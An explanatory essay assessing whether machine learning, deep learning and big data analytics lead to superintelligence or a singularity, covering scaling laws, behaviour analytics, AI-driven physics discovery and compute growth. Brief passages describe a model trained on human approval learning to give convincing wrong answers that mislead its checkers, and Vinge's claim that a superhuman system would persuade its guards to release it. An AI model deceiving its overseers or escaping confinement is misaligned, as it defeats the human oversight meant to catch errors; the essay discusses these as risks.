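# Whether machine learning, deep learning and big data analytics lead step by step to artificial superintelligence or a technological singularity

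## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some technologists, researchers and writers believe that steady improvement in machine learning, deep learning and big data analytics will lead to ASI step by step. Some add that this could be followed by a technological singularity, a supposed point at which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control.

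The idea is older than the methods now associated with it. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, based largely on steady improvements in computer hardware. Learning from data became central to the argument later. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil credits new algorithms and the arrival of big data with breakthroughs that came sooner than even experts expected.

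### From data analysis to agents

The relations among big data, machine learning, deep learning and AI agents are more complicated than the phrase "step by step" suggests. The phrase implies a single sequence, with big data at the start and AI agents near the end.

Big data analytics is the search for patterns and predictions in datasets too large or varied to process by hand. For example, a supermarket chain analyses a billion receipts to find which goods sell together. A bank models each customer's normal spending to flag a stolen card, which is an example of behaviour analytics. The output is usually a pattern, a forecast or a score, and a person chooses the question beforehand.

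Machine learning means methods that fit a program's behaviour to data or feedback instead of having programmers write each rule by hand. To build a spam filter this way, engineers collect examples of spam and ordinary mail, and a training procedure finds settings that separate the two. Machine learning extended data analysis by producing programs that act on the patterns found. Much of big data analytics uses machine learning, but an analyst can count receipts without it, and a learning method can run on only fifty examples.

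Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network consists of simple connected units with adjustable numbers called parameters. In older machine learning, a person typically decided which features of the data mattered, such as the number of exclamation marks in an email. A deep network learns its own features from raw text or pixels. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, attributes the success of large networks mainly to better hardware and plentiful data, which together made it possible to do vision and language tasks that hand-designed methods had handled badly.

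General-purpose language models are deep networks that first learn by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text itself contains the right answer. This training gave language models a wider range of abilities than a single-purpose system such as a spam filter. One model can translate, write software and discuss a contract, because all of these occur in the text it learned from. Developers then train the model further on human judgements of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

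An AI agent is a model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds back the result. The model then proposes the next action, and this repeats until the task is finished. Agents added the ability to pursue a task through many steps, and developers can run them in teams.

So most of the terms are nested. Today's leading agents contain language models, which are deep networks, which are products of machine learning. Big data analytics only partly fits this pattern, because it is a related practice that shares some of the same tools and data.

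### How a model reduces its error

A simple example shows what "learning" means here. Suppose a courier firm wants to predict delivery times from distance. Its model is a single rule that multiplies the distance in kilometres by some number to get the time in minutes. The firm has data from two past deliveries, one of 2 km that took 10 minutes and one of 4 km that took 20.

Training starts from a bad guess, say 3. The model then predicts 6 and 12 minutes, which is 4 and 8 minutes short. Squaring the two misses and taking the average gives an error of 40. The program works out in which direction the error falls, and how steeply, and shifts the number a little that way:

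| Step | The number | Predictions (minutes) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 and 12 | 40 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.6 and 15.2 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 4.28 | about 8.6 and 17.1 | about 5.2 |

More steps bring the number closer to 5, where the error is zero. With real data the error would settle above zero, because real deliveries over the same distance take different times. Nobody entered the figure of five minutes per kilometre into the program. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent.

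A language model learns in essentially the same way, but with billions of adjustable numbers instead of one. Its error measures how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Training directly lowers only this error, on one body of data. People disagree about the separate question of whether a low enough error on human text brings general intelligence with it.

### AGI and ASI

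Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the median human as the standard for AGI. Their standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher and requires broad ability. AlphaGo, which beat champions at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

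Their definition requires an ASI to reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. The ASI would also be perhaps ten times faster, so it would take about one year to outdo 20,000 experts who had put in 200,000 person-years of skilled work. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could "solve" any problem by first building an ASI and handing the problem over to it.

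Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They rejected it, partly because it could mislead readers into thinking that such a system would have no use for people. No experiment can determine exactly when a system crosses the threshold they kept, because nobody can assemble the comparison groups. They do not think this matters much, because they treat intelligence as a continuum. The formal measure behind their view, the Legg–Hutter score, averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, giving more weight to simpler tasks.

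People who predict "superintelligence" may mean different levels of ability, so it helps to check which one a prediction refers to. A system that matched experts in every field but did not surpass them would fall between AGI and ASI on this scale, though many people would call it superintelligent. Even an ASI would not be omnipotent, because the limits set by physics and the theory of computation would still apply.

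The leading systems of December 2026 are superhuman at many tasks but still too uneven for either label to fit well. Agents have translated Bun, a software tool of some 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. OpenAI's agents have found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws that let an ordinary user gain administrator privileges in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. Teams of agents have run tournaments between hypotheses to look for new uses for existing drugs. OpenAI's systems have also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. Genewein and colleagues, who list these feats, say the top results are achievable for now only at high cost, and judge current models "not yet general enough" to count as AGI.

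### What people have meant by "singularity"

The word "singularity" has always had more than one meaning. Vinge traces it to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, paraphrased by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essential feature of a singularity is intelligence greater than human. Without that, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

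Under Vinge's definition, this intelligence could come from a computer, a large network together with its users, interfaces that join people closely to machines, or biological improvement of the brain. Once it exists, it would drive further progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter timescale, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

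In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period when technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. To unenhanced people this would look like a rupture in history, but people who had merged with their technology would be able to keep up. In his questions and answers on the book, Kurzweil gives a more specific marker, which is machine intelligence gaining access to its own design and improving it in ever faster cycles until unaided human minds can no longer follow. There he gives the date as 2045.

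By 2024 Kurzweil had shifted the emphasis again, using "singularity" for the merger itself, in which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud and multiply their computing power millions of times. He still expects it in 2045.

These definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose that in 2040 an ASI runs in data centres, designs its own successors and remakes the economy, while human brains stay as they are. This would fully meet Vinge's definition of the singularity. It would also fit Kurzweil's marker of machines that surpass unaided minds, but it would lack the merger central to the 2024 definition. The first step in assessing a claim that the singularity has begun, or is impossible, is therefore to find out which definition it uses.

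### Growth that speeds up, and growth that becomes infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value, as when one divides by a number that shrinks to zero. Exponential growth never produces a singularity, because a quantity with a constant doubling time is finite on every date. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double in number every few days. The owner of the lake sees no cause for worry while the pads cover less than one per cent of it, but seven doublings later they cover all of it.

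For a quantity to become infinite at a finite date, its doublings have to come faster and faster. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit within two years, because the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... add up to two years.

| Years elapsed | Doubles every year | Each doubling takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
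| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | no finite value |

The difference depends on how much existing knowledge speeds up the growth of new knowledge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil works through both cases for "world knowledge" about building computers. Growth is exponential if doubling the knowledge doubles the rate at which people add to it. If doubling the knowledge quadruples that rate, growth follows the right-hand column and becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens whenever the rate is proportional to the knowledge raised to any fixed power greater than 1.

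Kurzweil does not believe in the infinite version, because matter and energy appear to be finite. The appendix instead settles on double exponential growth, an intermediate form in which the doubling time keeps shrinking but the quantity stays finite on every date. The evidence offered was that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. Kurzweil later reports that a dollar in the early 2020s bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, or about one doubling every sixteen months. This is still fast exponential growth, but it does not show the continued shortening of the doubling time that double exponential growth requires.

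*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), goes further, arguing that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially and that there is no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence. Genewein and colleagues are more open to faster-than-exponential growth for a while, because if AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate could rise as AI improves. But in finite systems, friction usually slows growth into an S-shaped curve, and nobody yet knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

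The infinity therefore makes no practical difference. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) compares the singularity to the horizon around a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can hardly see, and agrees that it is not a single moment. The important questions are how long the period of rapid change lasts and how far it goes.

### Why speed matters for catastrophic risk

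People make dangerous technology safer mostly by noticing problems and correcting them. Developers test a model, find that it deceives users or helps attackers, and change it; regulators study the incident and write rules. Each round takes months or years, so faster AI progress leaves fewer rounds before systems can do irreversible damage. If the lily pads double yearly, they go from one per cent to full cover in about seven years; if they double monthly, they take about seven months. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, they take just under two years, and most of the change happens in the final months. Measurement may not give much warning, since Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell early in such a process whether the forces speeding it up will outweigh those slowing it down. Vinge, who counted human extinction among the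 possible outcomes, doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman system, because one that thought a million times faster than its guards would eventually persuade them to release it. Slower progress would not remove that danger, but it would leave more time to find out whether Vinge was right while the systems are still weak.

### Four claims inside one

The statement that machine learning leads to superintelligence and a singularity bundles together at least four claims:

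1. AI progress will continue.
2. Progress will reach ASI without a new principle, meaning with deep learning, more computing power, more data and the kind of refinements that researchers already make.
3. Progress will amplify itself, because AI will help to build better AI.
4. All this will happen soon.

People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another. For example, a chart of rising test scores supports the claim that progress will continue, but by itself it is weak evidence that AI will take over its own development.

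The claim that AI will reach ASI implies that progress is not about to stop, but progress could continue without leading to ASI, for example if AI only became cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends in hardware and algorithms hold. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. That could disrupt whole professions even if the best systems never became more capable than they are now.

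A person can reject the sufficiency of present methods and still expect self-amplification. Erden argues that networks trained by gradient descent destroy old knowledge when they learn something new, and that nobody can take them apart and re-engineer them as one would an engine. Erden concludes that AI needs a different design, but treats an AI-driven singularity as a grounded prospect once such a design exists.

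If scale is all that ASI requires, human engineers with enough money and electricity could also build it with little help from AI in the research. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly tenfold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 100,000.

Self-amplification has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, recursive self-improvement, means only that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The strong form, self-sustaining acceleration, means that progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. If each generation of models makes research one and a half times as fast, but each new generation takes twice as much research as the last, then a generation that takes twelve months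 is followed by one that takes sixteen and another that takes about twenty-one. Progress slows even though AI is improving AI the whole time. If each generation instead takes only a quarter more research than the last, the intervals shrink from twelve months to ten and then to a little over eight.

No one can test "soon" without a date. Vinge's latest date was 2030, and Kurzweil's date is 2045. Someone who expects the same self-improving machines in 2100 accepts every item on the list except the last.

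## What big data and behaviour analytics contribute

Security teams use behaviour analytics to spot stolen passwords, much as banks use it to spot stolen cards. The security version, *user and entity behaviour analytics*, builds a profile of each person or device and flags departures that may point to a hijacked account or a dishonest employee, according to *Blockchain and AI* (2026). Because this software already monitors people and predicts their behaviour, it can look like an early stage of something much more capable.

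### How a behaviour analytics system works

*Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025) divides log-based anomaly detection into four steps: collecting logs, parsing them, grouping them into a numerical form, and detecting anomalies. Computers write a log line, usually a time and a message, whenever someone signs in, opens a file or triggers an error. A parser turns these lines into fields such as user, action and amount. The system then groups the fields by user and period. For Maria, an accountant, one day might become "nine logins, 300 megabytes downloaded, nothing after midnight".

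Next the system needs a baseline of what is normal for Maria. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) uses a moving average for this, giving recent days more weight. A simple version multiplies the old baseline by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times today's figure. If Maria's baseline was 200 megabytes and she downloads 300 today, the new baseline is 210.

The score measures how far a day departs from the baseline. If Maria's downloads usually vary by about 50 megabytes around 200, the 300-megabyte day scores 2 and a 900-megabyte day scores 14. The system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold, and a human analyst investigates. The 2026 framework has one threshold for an early warning and a higher one for a confirmed alert, and it adjusts both to each user's record, so a trusted employee needs a higher score to trigger an alert. A patient thief can still avoid detection by taking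 slightly more each week, because the baseline rises with the thefts.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is hostile, that the system detects 99% of hostile sessions, and that it raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. A million sessions then produce these results:

| | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about 1 in 100. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the hostile sessions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

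Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same calculation to a medical test and then to a small office network that produced a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every hostile record, it would have to limit false alarms to 1 in 100,000 ordinary records for two thirds of its alerts to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop caring about the alarms.

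*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They later traced the false alarms to the base rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, also found that the base-rate fallacy still affects cybersecurity.

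Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested behaviour baselines in a simulated company with 35 sources of logs and 415,040 events a day. On their own, the baselines detected 56% of the attacks and raised 317 false alarms a day. If the analysts had time for only ten false alarms a day, the baselines detected 7%, while combining weak signals about linked people and devices detected 71%. But the simulation logged everything perfectly, and on real login records the methods detected the staged attacks within the limit only once. Collecting more data does not fix this by itself because, as Axelsson pointed out, faster computers produce more ordinary records, while the number of intrusions probably grows more slowly.

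### Why a perfect detector would still be narrow

If engineers removed all of these errors, the system would always label sessions correctly as hostile or harmless. It would be superhuman in that one domain, as AlphaGo is in Go, but it still could not write a contract or plan an experiment, because its training rewarded it only for labelling sessions.

Improving a detector that works from logs would not make it generally intelligent, even though a perfect detector might have to be. Telling a thief from an accountant with a deadline may require an understanding of jobs, motives and office life, and the logs do not contain that information. If Maria copies the same files at the same hour for her employer on Monday and for a rival on Tuesday, the two records may be identical, and no method can separate identical records. To do better, the system would need emails, calendars and something able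 to interpret them. Engineers could add a language model for that purpose, but the general ability would then come from outside the detector.

### From security software to a singularity

Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022), in *Super-forecasting the ‘technological singularity’ risks from artificial intelligence*, argue that the continued use of AI for defence and security could eventually lead to a singularity. They begin with intrusion detection, spam filters and user behaviour analytics. They forecast that companies will hand more security work to AI because networks have outgrown what their human staff can manage, and that attackers will use AI to study defences and corrupt the data that defensive systems learn from. They think a singularity "seems inevitable", so they aim to reduce the risk from it rather than rule it out.

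The forecasts about security are plausible, but they give little support to the forecast of a singularity. The evidence is mainly a literature review and a chart of how often people searched Google for AI, cybersecurity and cyber risk. The chart measures public interest, which is weak evidence of what AI can do. To support the claim that a singularity is inevitable, Radanliev and colleagues cite only Good's article on the intelligence explosion. But Good's argument starts from a machine that can already design better machines, and it gives no reason to think that an intrusion detector will become one.

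Three large steps are missing. A program that sorts network traffic would have to gain general ability, and that ability would have to become skill at AI research. Each improvement would then have to make the next one easy enough to find that progress speeds up. The paper comes closest to describing these steps in one line, which proposes teaching a defensive algorithm to write improved algorithms with Samsara, a programming language for algebraic calculations. But access to a language does not give a program the ability to invent anything. The same passage mentions automatic tuning, which picks the best settings for a learning method people have already designed.

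The argument would be stronger if it started from the arms race that Radanliev and colleagues describe. Attackers and defenders both have reason to pay for more capable and more independent AI, and their money could speed up its development. But these incentives could explain only why security firms buy general models, not how anomaly detection would produce one.

### Can enough data replace theory?

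The step-by-step view rests on a broader idea, that enough data can replace understanding. Chris Anderson (2008), then editor of the magazine *Wired*, stated this idea boldly in *The End of Theory*, writing that companies like Google "don't have to settle for models at all". Anderson thought that with petabytes of data, scientists could rely on statistical patterns instead of forming and testing hypotheses, as they had done before.

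The Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira made a more careful case in 2009. They argued that in tasks such as translation, simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, because human language is too irregular for a compact set of rules. The success of language models has since confirmed their point about data, although these models are complex.

Physicists had a practical objection to Anderson. Carroll (2008), in *What Good is a Theory?*, noted that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create about 10 petabytes of data a second but store only about 15 petabytes a year, or about a second and a half's worth. Physicists therefore needed a theory to decide in advance which collisions to keep.

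Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's Google searches, is a well-known failure of the data-first approach. In early 2013, its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure, according to David Lazer and colleagues in *Science* (2014). Drawing on their analysis, *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (Helbing, 2015) attributes the error to advertising, which changed what people searched for, and to Google's repeated changes to its search algorithm. The link between searches and illness held only while search habits and the algorithm stayed the same. The search data were still useful, since Lazer's group got better estimates by combining them with official reports than by using either source alone.

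The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the more general reason why patterns are not enough. He distinguishes seeing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if someone changed one of them. Suppose a firm sends its 200 most careless employees on a security course. Before the course, 20% of them click on a fake email, and afterwards 15% do. Among the other 800 employees, 5% click both times. In the later records, people who took the course click three times as often as those who did not, so a program given only those records might report that the course does harm. Ten times as many records of the same kind would only make the 15% and the 5% more precise. To find out what the course does, the firm needs either an assumption about who was sent on it or an experiment that assigns places at random.

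Pearl's point is about the limits of what anyone can learn from observation alone. A machine could still run its own experiments, and recent tests have begun to measure how well AI does this.

### Helbing's challenge

Helbing thought Anderson's thesis lacked a proper foundation. He proposed testing whether universal machine-learning algorithms could discover the laws of nature from huge masses of experimental data, without the support of human knowledge and intelligence.

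Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a case where the right answer was known. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network, similar in type to a language model, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force and looked for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance. The formulas they found made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems, and one left out distance entirely. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but for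 little else.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed part of the failure to the experimental set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When they also gave the network only the two most recent positions, its internal activity tracked the gravitational force almost exactly. When given 100 positions, the network fitted ellipses, much as Kepler had done before Newton, and its long-range predictions were better.

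That last result is a problem for Anderson's view, because the network that predicted best was further from Newton's law. Training that rewards only prediction would therefore have favoured the ellipses. People also chose the limit of two positions, knowing that Newtonian mechanics needs no more. They had to know about force to look for it inside the network, which never produced a written law itself.

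Specialised programs have done better. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, review a long series of programs that search for explicit formulas, including AI Feynman, which recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. A survey, *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), credits a system called AI-Newton with deriving physical laws from raw data on its own. This may come closest to passing Helbing's test, but he asked about universal algorithms, and AI-Newton's designers built it to look for laws. Shalyt and colleagues also find that the most prominent recent successes, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, predict accurately without producing a formula.

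Language models come closer to the universal learner Helbing had in mind, and they can design experiments. Because they have already been trained on physics textbooks, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested them in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. A model could release test particles, observe their motion and revise its hypotheses. To pass, it had to both predict new motions and explain the law. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds in one attempt and half of them in five. GPT-5.5 predicted motions more accurately but passed only 22% in one attempt and 36% in five, which again shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee understanding. Both did badly in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions.

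Wiemann and colleagues told the models to look for a law and warned them that it might be unusual. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave neither the task nor the warning. They let models explore simulated rooms where one physical law was altered, for example so that two balls rise when they come close together. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other eleven models never did. With a task and a clue, Astra's rate rose to 28.6%. Its experiments supported almost everything it reported, but it often stopped at a partial finding. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 16.7% of attempts but never backed up its whole report with evidence. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not help Astra, because it usually stopped after about 40.

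So AI can now find some unfamiliar laws by experiment, at least in small artificial worlds. None of these language models met Helbing's condition of working without human knowledge, since they learned to reason about physics from human writing. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested a harder test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at Einstein's 1915 theory of general relativity. Models of roughly this kind exist, but they are still weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checked several models built from historical text against 2,344 events and found that they mostly had no knowledge of events after their cutoff dates. One of them, GPT-1900, correctly answers 37% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%.

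### Human records as training material

The stronger link between big data and superintelligence is that general models learn from large datasets. A log line records only that Maria opened a spreadsheet at 9:04, while an email might explain what was wrong with the spreadsheet and how she fixed it. A model that learns to predict millions of such explanations picks up some of the skill they describe, though the work on orbits shows that accurate prediction can also rest on shortcuts.

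After this first stage, developers use records of what people prefer. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second network, a reward model, to give every answer a score. In the usual method, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

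If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 point higher, people would choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. The reward model is a kind of behaviour model, because it predicts what a person will choose. Security teams use such predictions to flag unusual actions, whereas AI developers use them to adjust a language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

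Records of people's work serve a similar purpose. Software projects keep bug reports, the code that fixed each bug and the tests that confirmed the fix. Developers can give an agent the faulty code and the report, let it attempt a fix and reward it when the tests pass. Recordings of people using a computer can show an agent how to fill in a form or move data between programs. In fields without automatic tests, experts write tasks and marking schemes, and another model marks the answers, much as in DiscoverPhysics. Wiemann and colleagues think such training could raise scores on their benchmark, since models that fail on the first attempt often succeed on a later one. They caution that the gain might not carry over to science in general.

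Learning from human records also has limits. People cannot reliably reward a proof they cannot follow, and a model trained to earn their approval may learn to give wrong answers that look right. This is a safety problem as well as a limit on ability, because the model may mislead the people checking it. Tests that do not depend on anyone's opinion avoid part of the problem. A proof checker accepts a valid proof even if no person would have thought of it, so a model can use it to improve beyond the people whose work it first learned from. It is much harder to see how a model could do this in fields such as politics or management, where results take years to appear and experts disagree about what caused them.

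## The view that scaling deep learning is enough

The simplest reason to expect deep learning to reach ASI without a new principle is that larger models trained on more data have kept getting better. People who hold this view often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation work best in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Within a single project, computing power stays roughly the same, so researchers make progress by building in what human experts know. Over a longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods can use it. Sutton gives the example of the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers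 who had tried to capture human understanding of chess.

Chess also shows why computation alone is not enough. A player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so checking every line six moves deep means examining about 1.8 billion positions, and looking one move further takes about 35 times as much computing. If the algorithm skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, the same computer can look up to twice as far ahead. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic problem, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently. Sutton's lesson is therefore a good reason to prefer methods that improve with computing power, but it includes no estimate of how much they improve.

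### What ten times more compute buys

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, supplied such an estimate for language models in 2020. They found that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, its training data and its training compute grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula, a scaling law:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.
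- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a describe how quickly the error due to limited size shrinks, and B and b do the same for limited data.

Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. An error of L means that the model typically assigned a probability of e^−L to the token that actually came next, here about 14%.

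Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Ten times as much compute therefore pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens:

| Training compute | Avoidable error | Total error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.247 | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| 10 times more | 0.175 | 1.865 | 15.5% |
| 100 times more | 0.124 | 1.814 | 16.3% |
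| 1,000 times more | 0.088 | 1.778 | 16.9% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.690 | 18.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining avoidable error, so halving that error takes about a hundred times as much compute. The gains are dependable, but each further gain of the same size takes more compute.

The formula also helps developers decide how to divide their compute between model size and training data. Kaplan's group had recommended putting most of it into larger models. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about as much compute as Chinchilla did. The formula predicts an error of 1.99 for Gopher, and the smaller Chinchilla did perform better.

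Scaling laws summarize past training runs, and no theory guarantees that the next run will follow them. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got different constants, including a higher floor on the loss. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note cases where the simple versions fail.

### How fast effective compute grows

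A developer can get the effect of a larger computer by finding an algorithm that needs less computing. Genewein and colleagues therefore multiply three yearly growth rates to estimate the growth of effective compute:

- Hardware improvements have raised the computing power that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
- Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
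- Algorithms have improved so that reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a third as much training compute each year. One measure of this is the compute needed to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

Multiplying the three factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten. The first two factors alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth they report for the largest training runs. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would be 10 billion times larger after a decade. That would be enough to run 10 billion copies of today's systems for every copy running now, which is more copies than there are people.

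The third factor, algorithmic progress, is the least certain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it is about sixfold a year, which would raise the product from 11.25 to 22.5. Over five years, the lower rate compounds to a factor of about 180,000 and the higher rate to about 5.8 million.

Multiplying the factors also ignores that each partly depends on the others. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, one method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, some of the expected algorithmic gains would not occur.

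Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling research compute while labour stays the same would then speed up progress by about 37%. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the development of better algorithms as well as the training of models.

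Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest that algorithms have recently mattered more than outsiders thought. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. That ceiling is only about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the 10^26 figure includes training after the first stage, though a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

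This supports the broad scaling view, which expects algorithms to keep improving, but weakens the narrower idea that developers only need to buy more chips. It also makes dangerous systems harder to detect from outside, because a government that watches only for very large training runs could miss a highly capable model. According to McCandlish, Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold it had earlier supported.

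### Practice, and more time to think

Language models first learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning then trains them on their own attempts at problems. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times and a program finds four of the answers correct. Training makes the steps in those four attempts more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. After many rounds on many problems, the model solves more of them, and it may develop useful behaviours that nobody demonstrated, such as checking its work.

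This practice made extra computation during answering more useful. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can do more work on harder problems. Developers can also let it try several times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the model will find one within 20 attempts about 88% of the time.

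In practice, a model's repeated attempts at a problem are not fully independent. In the simulated worlds of DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 had a single-attempt pass rate of 26%. Five independent attempts at that rate would have passed about 78% of the worlds, but the model passed only half with five attempts. Some worlds were too hard for it, and repeated attempts helped less there.

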